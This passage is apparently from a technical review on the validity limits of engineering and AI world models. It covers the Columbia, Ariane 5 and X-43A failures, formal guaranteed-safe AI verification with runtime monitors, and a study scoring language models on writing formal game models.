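A similar problem affects predictions about actions that nobody has taken. Operational data come only from the conditions in which the system ran, and operators choose their actions for reasons the data may not include. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) shows that such data cannot certify a twin's predictions about interventions without strong assumptions, such as that no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome. A monitor for an AI system's world model would have the same limit.

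Suppose doctors give a drug to the 60% of patients who look sickest, but the records don't show why they chose those patients. Of the treated patients, 30% die, compared with 10% of the others. If a digital twin reproduces both figures by modeling the difference as an effect of the drug, it will predict that treatment triples the risk of death. But if 40% of the treated patients would have died without the drug, the drug helped them. The twin would then lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug, even though it matches the records perfectly.

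*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* therefore proposes searching for predictions that must be wrong. In the example, 42% of all patients took the drug and survived. If everyone had taken it, survival would have been at least 42%, and at most 82% if all the patients who had not taken it also lived. A twin that predicts 90% is wrong regardless of what the records omit. The method extends these bounds to sequences of actions. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) applies it to a physiology simulator's predictions for sepsis, using intensive-care records. However, the bounds can be wide. The misleading twin predicts 70% survival, which is within the bounds, so this test would not reject it.

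## Accidents in which models were used outside their range

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The engineers who assessed the damage had a formula and some unclear film of the launch, but no measurements of the damaged wing to check their predictions against. They concluded that the strike was not dangerous. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage, and the shuttle broke up, killing its seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs how the engineers reached their conclusion.

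### The Crater formula

Analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris penetrates the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. It began as a 1966 equation for micrometeoroid damage, and engineers adapted it to the tiles between 1979 and 1985:

$$p=\frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

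$p$ is the depth of penetration, and $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the projectile's length, diameter and density. $V$ is the component of the projectile's velocity perpendicular to the tile (the printed report has "foam", evidently a slip), and $V^*$ is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating. $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's compressive strength and density, and 0.0195 is an empirical constant.

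Engineers normally used Crater on launch day to judge the threat from small debris, mostly ice from the tank. In tests, they fired projectiles of at most 3 cubic inches at single tiles. Nobody tested anything larger, because nobody believed that larger debris could hit the shuttle. Boeing's first two estimates of the foam's size work out at 800 and 1,920 cubic inches, the second being 640 times the volume of the largest test projectile. The Board later settled on about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times that volume.

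| Quantity | Declared or tested range | Columbia analysis | In range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Density of the foam | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 | Yes |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 | Yes |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches | No |
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches | No |
| Tile material | LI-900 | LI-900 and LI-2200 | Partly |

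The first four rows give the declared ranges of the equation's inputs. Someone who checked only those would have found three inputs in range and one at three times its limit, which sounds much less serious than the factor of 400 for volume. Volume is not an input, so it had no declared limit. The declared ranges also went beyond the tests, because they allowed a diameter of 2 inches when the largest test block measured 3 by 1 by 1 inches. For a given shape, density and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter, so the equation predicts that a 6-inch piece penetrates three times as deep as a 2-inch one. No test had shown whether real damage grows in the same way.

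### Extrapolating the conservatism

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers from NASA and its contractors, discounted this result because Crater had predicted too much damage in the tests with small projectiles and did not account for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

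The first argument also requires extrapolating the formula's error. For example, when the formula predicts a penetration depth of 3 inches in a tile 2 inches thick, the foam stops inside the tile only if the formula overpredicts by a factor of more than 1.5 for foam of that size. The tests had measured the overprediction only for projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, so the engineers had no more evidence for extrapolating the error than for extrapolating the depth. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes Crater as conservative within its validated limits and says its precision outside them is "unknown".

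A model's error can change direction with the size of the system, as the reactor code TRAC's did in tests of emergency cooling water. Criticality engineers generally do not relax their limit because a model has erred on the safe side, even when the system resembles the benchmarks. The Columbia engineers relied on a safe-side error even though the conditions they were assessing were much less like the tests of their model.

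The argument about the dense layer was better, since the layer exists and would resist the foam. But it shows the direction of the error, not its size, and the team had no theory or tests showing that the layer would stop such a large piece. The accident did not test the argument, because the foam that destroyed Columbia hit the front edge of the wing, which has no tiles.

### The leading edge

Panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite, protect the leading edge. The analysts used a similar formula for these panels, originally meant to help designers choose their thickness. Engineers had calibrated it in 1984 by firing ice at the panels. The formula predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees. A separate analysis of the debris's path produced 15 possible strikes, of which 12 were on tiles and only one was on the leading edge, at 21 degrees.

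Taken at face value, the formula therefore predicted penetration in that one case. The team concluded, without further calculation, that the foam would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees because foam is less dense than ice. But the foam was also much bigger than the ice cylinders, which were 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. Each cylinder would have weighed about 34 grams, while foam with the volume and density in the table weighs about 760 grams, more than 20 times as much. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody did another analysis of the panels.

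As Warwick reported in *Flight International*, investigators tested the question directly on 7 July 2003 by firing a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at 237 metres per second at the underside of a leading-edge panel taken from another shuttle. The flat side of the foam hit the panel and made a hole about 400 millimetres square. Investigators thought this was larger than the hole in Columbia's wing but still within the range that would have let in enough hot gas to destroy Columbia. In an earlier test, a corner of the foam had hit first and the panel had only cracked. The two shots show that foam could break a panel and that the foam's orientation strongly affects the damage. They do not give the probability of a hole, especially as panels vary widely in impact resistance.

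### What reached the managers

The analyst who ran Crater had formal training but had used the program only twice before. He or she had reservations about applying it to this foam. Until then, more experienced Boeing engineers in California had performed or overseen such analyses. Responsibility had just moved to Houston, and this was the first mission without the California engineers' direct involvement. The analyst did not consult them.

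On 24 January the team briefed the manager of the room that provides engineering support to missions. It stressed that many uncertainties remained, including the size of the foam compared with Crater's database. An hour later, the manager summarized the work for the Mission Management Team without the charts. He called Crater "their official evaluation tool" and mentioned uncertainty about the debris's size, angle and point of impact. According to the transcript, he did not mention that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything used to test the tool. The official minutes omitted the foam strike. The Board found that neither audience heard a full account of the assumptions and their uncertainties.

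The engineers had wanted to look at the wing instead of relying on the calculation. NASA staff made three requests for images of it in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The Board found that managers expected the engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous, when the usual requirement is to prove that a flight is safe. Engineers cannot prove either claim with a model whose error is unknown outside its range, so the decision depends on who has to supply the proof.

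The reassurance was harmful because there was still time to act. Crater's result came on the third or fourth day of the flight. NASA judged in a study for the investigation that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible if managers had known of catastrophic damage before the seventh day.

### Ariane 5 and a reused component

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, including its software, was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

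One part of the software aligned the system before lift-off. It also kept running for about 40 seconds afterwards, so that an Ariane 4 crew could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality.

The alignment software calculated a quantity called the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The developers had looked for operations that could fail in this way, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to help keep the computer's workload within its 80% target, and because they reasoned that these values were either physically limited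 or had a large margin of safety.

The assumption that the horizontal bias could not reach the limit was correct for the first 40 seconds of Ariane 4's flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the bias grows in proportion to velocity, a value that peaked at a quarter of the limit on Ariane 4 would exceed the limit on Ariane 5.

The conversion failed in the backup unit and, about 0.05 seconds later, in the active unit, which ran the same software. Both units shut down. The main computer processed the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

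Crater is a predictive model, and the question was how accurate its output was. Ariane's inertial reference system was a working part of the rocket, and the assumption that failed concerned an internal value with a sharp limit. Crater returned a depth for the foam without any warning, whereas the Ariane software detected the overflow immediately. Detection didn't save the rocket because the specified response was to shut down the processor, which makes sense for a random hardware fault in one of two units but not for a design error that affects both. A range check therefore helps only if the action that follows it is appropriate.

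Predictive models helped to hide the problem that caused the Ariane 501 failure. In many simulations of the complete flight, engineers replaced the two inertial reference systems with purpose-built software models, partly for the precision of the test signals and the ability to simulate equipment failures. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these reasons as technically valid but concluded that including the real system could have revealed the failure. After the accident, a simulation with the real software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

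The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the system's specification, so no test of the equipment used it. The source code contained no justification for leaving the variable unprotected, and the volume of other documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The Inquiry Board wanted a "declaration of limitation" to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. It also recommended putting trajectory data into specifications and checking every implicit assumption in the code against the restrictions on the equipment's use. The declaration and the trajectory data are both necessary, because a reviewer cannot use a declared velocity limit without knowing how fast the new rocket will fly.

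### The X-43A and its inherited models

Five years later, NASA lost the first X-43A, an unpiloted research aircraft designed to fly at more than five times the speed of sound. A B-52 dropped the aircraft and its booster, which was adapted from the first stage of the Pegasus rocket. Because of the B-52's weight limits, the booster had to fly lower than a Pegasus normally does, in denser air. Aerodynamic forces are proportional to dynamic pressure, which near the speed of sound was 650 pounds per square foot, compared with about 300 on a typical Pegasus flight.

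NASA treated the Pegasus as off-the-shelf equipment and modified its existing models for the new shape, according to *The X-43 Fin Actuation System Problem*. About 11.5 seconds after release, the vehicle began to roll from side to side with growing force. The rudder's actuator stalled, and the vehicle went out of control.

The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003) attributes the mishap to a control system that was deficient for the trajectory because inaccurate models had overestimated its margins. One of these was the gain margin, the factor by which the control system's response can increase before the vehicle becomes unstable. The required gain margin was 6 decibels. The original models predicted 8 decibels in roll (a factor of about 2.5), but the corrected models gave less than 2 decibels (a factor of less than 1.26).

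This case is less clear-cut than the other two. The higher pressure was a major factor, and the models underestimated how much the fin mechanism would flex under load. But engineers had also entered wind-tunnel data incorrectly and left out changes to the vehicle's outer shape, both of which would have been errors in any flight conditions. Even the corrected models predicted a stable flight. Investigators could reproduce the loss only by combining all the corrections with the uncertainties in the models' parameters.

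### The limits of case reports

Investigations like these are good evidence of how people come to ignore a model's limits. Investigators can read memory chips, e-mails and transcripts that outsiders rarely see, and they can repeat the critical step, as they did with the foam and the Ariane software. Printing the range more prominently might have helped the Ariane reviewers, who never saw the limit, but it would have made little difference to the Columbia engineers, who knew about the limit and argued that it didn't matter.

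Case reports cannot show how dangerous out-of-range use is in general, because they leave out the projects that did not end in accidents. Suppose 400 of 1,000 projects use a model outside its range, and 1% of the projects in each group fail. About four of the ten accident reports will then describe out-of-range use, even though it added no risk. The real share of projects that use a model outside its range is unknown, but Oberkampf has remarked that engineers make large extrapolations far more often than they think, which suggests that the share is not small.

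On Columbia's last flight, the shuttle carried bolt catchers to hold fragments of the bolts that release the booster rockets. According to the investigation's findings, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, the catchers' certification rested on extrapolation from similar but not identical devices, with no tests of the flight hardware. The investigators attributed the loss of the shuttle to foam, not to the bolt catchers, and examined the extrapolation only because of that loss.

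A record of harmless outcomes can make a risk look smaller than it is. After an earlier foam loss, NASA justified further flights partly on the grounds that foam had caused no "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights. The chair of Columbia's Mission Management Team called this rationale "lousy" in an e-mail during the mission. Even if all 112 flights had been equally exposed, a run without a loss would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 2.6% per flight, or about one in 38. But the foam that hit Columbia was larger than in any strike seen before, so the flights were not equally exposed.

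To estimate the risk of using a model outside its range, engineers would need to record such uses before knowing the outcomes, then count the failures and successes. Systematic tests can do part of this for a single formula, as the pipe-flow simulations did for Gnielinski's heat-transfer correlation below its declared minimum Prandtl number.

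## Putting the domain of validity into a formal safety guarantee

The Columbia engineers knew that the foam was far outside Crater's tests, but they still argued for a conclusion based on its results. A formal proof prevents this if it includes the limit as a premise, because its conclusion no longer follows when the limit is exceeded. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for developers of the most dangerous AI systems to supply such proofs, or at least a reliable numerical bound on the probability of harm. It argues that testing alone cannot rule out failures, because conditions in use may differ from those in the tests, and powerful AI systems will create new conditions.

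The guaranteed-safe AI framework has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. For an AI system that orders synthetic DNA, for example, the world model would relate DNA sequences to their ability to cause disease, the specification would forbid dangerous sequences, and the verifier would bound the risk of each order.

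A world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A policy $\pi$ is the AI system's rule for choosing actions. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a score $\psi(\pi,m)$ between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or bounds that score. Since the score depends on $m$, even a flawless proof applies only to the AI system's behavior in the modeled world.

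### What the framework asks of a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues require developers to represent the domain of applicability of each piece of the world model, along with the uncertainty about it. They also want people to be able to audit the relevant parts of the model or monitor them at run time. They rank approaches to building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

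| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and the code contain unstated assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which developers test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Probabilistic cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
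| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

A single system can mix levels, for example by using a stronger model of its sensors than of the people around it. Level 5 needs no domain of validity, but without a world model, a verifier can check how outputs relate to inputs but not what the outputs cause.

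At level 4, a sound abstraction is a simpler model that allows for everything the detailed laws could produce. This relation is looser than the homomorphism between two models of a post office, because the simpler model may also allow behavior that the laws exclude. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics is unfinished, but they think the best current theories are completely accurate in some domains. Quantum effects of gravity, for instance, appear irrelevant to present AI systems. They propose that the specification also forbid moving the system outside the domains where the theories are known to hold.

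Even perfect knowledge of physical laws would not be enough for a formal safety guarantee, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on the details of human cells, which modelers have to learn from observation.

### Turning a domain statement into a premise

A verifier needs the domain of validity written as a predicate, not as a sentence in a handbook. A predicate is a formula that is true or false for any given state and action. The verifier also needs an error bound that holds wherever the predicate is true. For the resistor that Van Mierlo and colleagues tested, the surrounding temperature $T$ is part of the state and the applied voltage $V$ is the action. The predicate is "$T=50$°C and $0\le V\le 48.1$ volts", and the error bound is 0.001 amperes.

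In general, let $f(x,u)$ be the real system's next state after action $u$ in state $x$, and let $g(x,u)$ be the model's prediction. With $D$ for the predicate and $\varepsilon$ for the error bound, the domain statement becomes

$$D(x,u)\;\Rightarrow\;\|f(x,u)-g(x,u)\|\le\varepsilon$$

A modeler can build this statement into the world model by having it return a set of possible next states:

$$m(x,u)=\begin{cases}\{\,y:\|y-g(x,u)\|\le\varepsilon\,\} & \text{if } D(x,u)\\ \text{all states} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

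If the error bound is correct, the set always contains the real next state. Outside the domain, the model allows any outcome, including harm, so the verifier has to reject any plan that might take the system outside the domain while it is running. The solver that designed the high-pass filter had no such rule.

### Why the argument is not circular

The remaining task is to prove, by induction over time steps, that the system stays inside the domain. The proof relies on the error bound, which applies only inside the domain. This is not circular, because the bound at one step depends only on where the system is at that step, and it limits where the system can be at the next.

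The proof starts with evidence, usually a measurement, that the first state is inside the domain. Suppose the state is inside at step $k$. The error bound then applies, so the next real state is within $\varepsilon$ of the prediction. If every prediction made from inside the domain is also inside it and at least $\varepsilon$ from its edge, the next real state is inside too. The same argument applies to every later step.

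For example, suppose a model multiplies the state by 0.5 at each step and is accurate to within 0.2 while the state is between −1 and 1. From anywhere in that range, the size of the next real state is at most

$$0.5\times1+0.2=0.7$$

This is less than 1, so the proof succeeds. If the factor is 0.9, the next state can reach $0.9+0.2=1.1$, and the proof fails. The model predicts at most 0.9, so a check that ignored the error would pass.

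A failed proof does not show that the real system will leave the domain, only that the evidence allows it to. The engineer can try to repair the proof with better evidence or a different action:

| Change per step | Error bound | Largest possible next state | Does the proof succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Multiply by 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | No |
| Multiply by 0.9, with a more accurate model | 0.1 | 1.0 | Yes, with no margin |
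| Multiply by 0.9, with a controller that subtracts 0.2 times the state | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes |

The predicate covers both states and actions because the error bound in the last row also has to hold for the controller's actions, which have a size of up to 0.2.

Choosing a smaller domain would not help, because for a factor $a$, a range from $-r$ to $r$ works only if $ar+\varepsilon\le r$, so $r$ must be at least $\varepsilon/(1-a)$. This minimum is 0.4 for a factor of 0.5 and 2 for a factor of 0.9. With a factor of 0.9, the engineer would therefore need evidence that the model is accurate over a range twice as wide as the current domain. If the steps are samples of a continuous motion, the proof must also include a bound on how far the system can move between them.

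### Robots that plan inside a trusted domain

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, used this kind of induction for simulated robots whose models are neural networks. They had to estimate the error bound from data. They define the domain as all states and actions within a certain distance of selected training points, and calculate

$$\varepsilon=L\,b+e$$

Here $e$ is the largest error at any training point in the domain, $b$ is the largest distance from any point in the domain to the nearest such training point, and $L$ is the maximum rate at which the error can change with distance. In the one-dimensional illustration, $L$ is 0.19, $b$ is 0.36 and $e$ is 0.12, so the model's error is at most about 0.19 throughout the domain.

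Their planner keeps every planned state and action at least $\varepsilon$ inside the domain. It also checks that at each step the controller can find an action that, according to the model, brings the robot back to the plan. Together, these conditions keep errors from accumulating and the robot always within $\varepsilon$ of the plan. The method requires at least as many independent controls as state variables, so it doesn't work for many machines.

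In 70 trials of a two-dimensional test, the system strayed from its plans by at most 0.199, within the error bound of 0.215. When the planner ignored the domain, the system strayed by 8.7 on average. When Knuth and colleagues switched off the corrections, it strayed by 12.8 on average, even though the plans respected the domain. Keeping a plan inside the domain therefore protects the system only if the system follows the plan.

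The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of $L$, the largest slope of an error that nobody can measure everywhere. Knuth and colleagues estimate it statistically from the steepest slopes in random samples. Their guarantee requires three such estimates, each with a 97.5% chance of being high enough, so it holds with a probability of $0.975^3$, or about 93%. This figure assumes independent samples and a real system without randomness, and the statistical theory behind it is exact only for infinitely large samples. For a robot arm, they checked for collisions only at random points within the error margin, so the guarantee does not rule out collisions at other points, although none occurred.

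Later work relaxed some of the restrictions. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) lets the error bound vary from place to place, so a planner can favor regions where the model is more accurate. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (2022) extends the approach to systems with random disturbances.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that AI agents update such reliability estimates while they learn. In one example, a warehouse robot's world model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. The verifier should mark that route as uncertified until the robot has more data. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test a complete system.

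### Small chances of error over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a world model that may turn out wrong at any step. If the probability of this is at most $p$ per step, a policy that provably meets the specification for $n$ steps in the model will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the chance of a modeling error is one in a million per step, the probability of staying safe over 10,000 steps is about 99%. It falls to about 37% if the chance of an error is one in ten thousand. Both figures are lower limits, since not every modeling error causes harm.

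The formula requires $p$ to limit the chance of an error at each step even when the model has been right at all the earlier ones. If $p$ limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, and we don't know how the errors are related, the safe lower limit is $1-np$. This is still 99% in the first case but zero in the second.

The 93% from Knuth and colleagues does not shrink as the number of steps grows, because if their estimates are high enough, the guarantee holds for any number of steps. An engineer therefore has to know whether an uncertainty concerns a fixed property of the model or a new risk at every step.

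Very low per-step error probabilities are also hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of an error is below one in a million per step, an engineer needs about three million independent steps without an error. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited time and then verifying it again. If the chance of an error is one in ten thousand per step, a run of 100 steps has a 99% guarantee, but 100 such runs in a row bring the guarantee back to 37% unless the checks between runs reduce the risk.

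### Joining models with contracts

A world model of anything large will have many parts, each with its own domain of validity. Braun and colleagues' contracts, which pair assumptions with guarantees, come from a broader method called assume-guarantee reasoning. In *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024) prove conditions under which the contracts of the parts yield a contract for the whole. They restrict assumptions to a component's inputs and guarantees to its states and outputs, which makes their rules simpler than Braun and colleagues' rule.

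When one component feeds another, everything the first guarantees about its output must satisfy the second's assumption about its input:

$$G_1\subseteq A_2$$

The chain then has the first component's assumption and the second's guarantee. If anyone had written down both ranges for horizontal velocity, a program could have compared them and found the assumption that Ariane 5 violated.

Loops are harder, because each component's assumption depends on the other's guarantee. For example, a component that instantly copies its input to its output satisfies the contract "if the input is at most 1, the output is at most 1". If an engineer connects its output back to its input, the contract still holds, but the value in the loop could be 5, because nothing ensures that the assumption holds. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns of such circular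 reasoning.

The solution is again induction over time. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud show that loops need a stronger kind of contract, in which the guarantee extends slightly further in time than the assumption. For example, if the copying component has a delay of one step and starts at zero, the value in the loop is always zero. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) applies this idea to continuous time by proving that the guarantees hold in one short interval and then carrying them over to the next.

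Suppose two copies of the first worked example influence each other. Each state becomes 0.5 times itself plus 0.2 times the other, with an error of up to 0.2. If both states are between −1 and 1, neither can exceed $0.5+0.2+0.2=0.9$ in magnitude at the next step, so the proof succeeds for the pair. If the weight on the other state is 0.4, the limit rises to 1.1 and the proof fails for the pair, although it still succeeds for each component on its own.

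### People as sets of possible behaviors

Some world models have to include people, and no model simple enough to inspect can predict them accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model define a set of possible behaviors for each person, and that the verifier check that the specification holds for every behavior in the set. This requires no probabilities, and the model can remain simple.

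For example, suppose a household robot takes 1.5 seconds to stop. If the world model allows people to move at up to 2 metres per second, a person can come 3 metres closer in that time. The robot therefore has to start braking while the gap is still at least 3 metres plus its own stopping distance. If the model also allows for people running at 8 metres per second, the 3 metres become 12, and the robot could hardly move in an ordinary home. A larger set of possible movements is more likely to include what people really do, but it leaves fewer actions that the verifier can approve.

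*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains that a proof for a permissive model also covers every more specific model whose behaviors all lie within it. The modeler therefore doesn't have to find the correct model of a pedestrian, only a set that includes it. But the limits of that set are still empirical claims. A model that limits everyone to 2 metres per second is wrong, for example, because children can run faster than that.

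### Monitors generated from the proof

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the deployed AI system for signs that the world model is inaccurate. They also call for a trustworthy backup system. In their example of a self-driving car, switching off the controller while the car is moving would be dangerous, so the backup must be able to bring the car to a safe state. The backup has a more limited specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. It needs a wider domain of validity because it has to work in conditions that the main model does not cover.

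Engineers can generate the monitor from the verified model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) illustrates this with a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose the tank can hold 10 litres and now contains 9.5, and the controller can adjust the flow at least once a second. The model permits a net inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second. The monitor checks the controller's choice before the valves move, so it would block an inflow of 0.6. It also checks that the water level changes as the model predicts. After one second at 0.2 litres per second, the tank should contain 9.7 litres, and a reading of 9.9 would mean the model is missing something, such as a second source of water.

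The residual tests used for digital twins flag statistically surprising readings. ModelPlex instead comes with a proof that if the monitor's conditions hold, the safety proof applies to the current run of the real system. If they do not hold, the safety proof no longer guarantees anything about that run, and the system switches to a fallback action. Mitsch and Platzer add that no guarantee is possible unless something limits how far the real system can deviate from the model.

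A monitor that checks only the safety property itself would detect a problem too late. Mitsch and Platzer's *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives the example of a car that must stay at least a foot from other cars. By the time the gap is one foot, a collision may be unavoidable, so the monitor has to check the stopping distance. A car that approaches an obstacle at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. The software can replace a bad control decision before it takes effect, but it can detect an error in the model only after the physical system has departed from the prediction.

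Sensor errors reduce the usable domain further. If the tank's sensor is accurate only to within 0.1 litres, the tank may hold 9.6 litres when the sensor reads 9.5, so the controller can safely allow at most 0.4 litres per second of inflow.

Some premises of a proof cannot be monitored (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) therefore recommends finding the weakest assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that the system can check efficiently while it runs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) automates part of this search for systems that use a neural network for perception. Because a proof about the network, the sensor and the environment together is infeasible, the method calculates what the rest of the system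 needs from the network's outputs and monitors whether the outputs meet those needs.

A monitor also needs a plan for responding to alarms. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying the signal, how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the problem.

### What a machine can and cannot check

A computer can check that the starting state, the predicate and the error bound together imply safety, and that the program running on the machine matches the controller in the proof. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses three theorem provers to build a chain of proofs from a model of a robot's motion to the robot's executable code. The proofs do not establish that the model describes the robot's physical surroundings faithfully, and monitors check that at run time.

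The error bound has to come from the kinds of evidence that other fields use, because no proof can establish that it holds for the real system. If the real error in the first worked example is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the state can reach $0.5+0.6=1.1$. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion no longer applies to the real system.

| Evidence | What it could supply | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation from a better theory | A bound for every point in a region, such as Gatland's for the pendulum | Effects that both theories omit |
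| Measurements behind a correlation | The typical error and its spread | Errors between or beyond the measured conditions |
| Benchmark experiments | A bias and an uncertainty, usually at 95% confidence for 95% of similar systems | Deciding which systems are similar |
| Scaled tests | Errors at several sizes | The error can change direction at full size |
| Conformal prediction for a surrogate | An interval that contains the true value in, say, 95% of cases | New cases have to resemble the old ones, and the 95% is only an average |
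| Run-time comparison | Early detection of a false bound | It cannot cover unmeasured quantities or untried actions |

The induction uses a bound that holds at every point in the domain, and only the derivation gives one. The statistical methods leave a chance of error that can build up over repeated steps. If a surrogate's 95% intervals miss independently at each step, the chance that all of them hold falls below half after 14 steps. Engineers could widen the bound with a margin, as criticality engineers do, but they would have to judge how large to make it, and the proof would depend on that judgement.

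The logical part will likely come to take less work. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes tools that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work at unprecedented speed. It also treats how to expand the types of system that people can model formally as an open question. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has shifted the main focus of the programme's applications from physical systems to cybersecurity.

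Software is well suited to proof because its code specifies exactly what it should compute. But proofs about running software also rely on a physical assumption about the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

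## Tests of AI world models and the dispute over their reach

A verifier needs a world model for each situation it deals with, and writing them all by hand would take too long, so proponents of guaranteed-safe AI expect AI systems to help draft them. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five large language models could turn written descriptions into formal world models. For simple games, nearly all the generated world models ran without errors, but only about a fifth matched the researchers' own model of the game.

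### World models written by language models

Djaffal and colleagues asked language models to write each world model as a stochastic game, which lists the players, the possible states, each player's available actions, the probability of each next state and what each player can observe. They wrote reference models for nine simple games. Each language model made three attempts at each game, producing 135 world models in total.

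A mechanical check tested whether each of the 135 world models ran and was internally consistent, for example whether the probabilities of the possible next states added up to 1. 134 of them passed.

A second test compared each world model with the reference. It first matched up the players, states and actions, so that different names did not count as errors, and then followed both models for up to three moves from the start. Coverage $C$ is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces. Precision $P$ is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference justifies. The score combines them:

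$$F_1=\frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

As a simplified example, suppose the reference has 10 transitions between states, and a generated model reproduces five of them but adds 15 others. Coverage is then 0.5, precision is 0.25 and the score is 0.33. Across the 134 valid game models, the average score was 0.366 and the median was 0.178. Only 28 matched the reference exactly.

| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Average score | Exact matches out of 27 |
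|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

All 27 of Claude Opus 5's game models passed the mechanical check, yet it had the lowest score. In one bidding game, it used four bid levels where the reference has two, although the task ruled out invented bid amounts. The resulting 101-state model was consistent but described a different game. The mechanical check could not detect this because it examines only the generated model and does not compare it with the situation. In simulation terms, it is verification without validation. An automated checklist of expected content also missed the problem and passed all 135 game models.

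The low scores probably exaggerate the errors. A generated model that splits one state into two loses points, even if a homomorphism maps it onto the reference and both give the same answers. Average scores varied more between games (from 0.10 to 0.63) than between language models, and Djaffal and colleagues suspect that some games have several reasonable formalizations. They also switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered the scores. They did not measure whether the differences would change a planner's decisions, the criterion Biglari and Denil use for traffic models.

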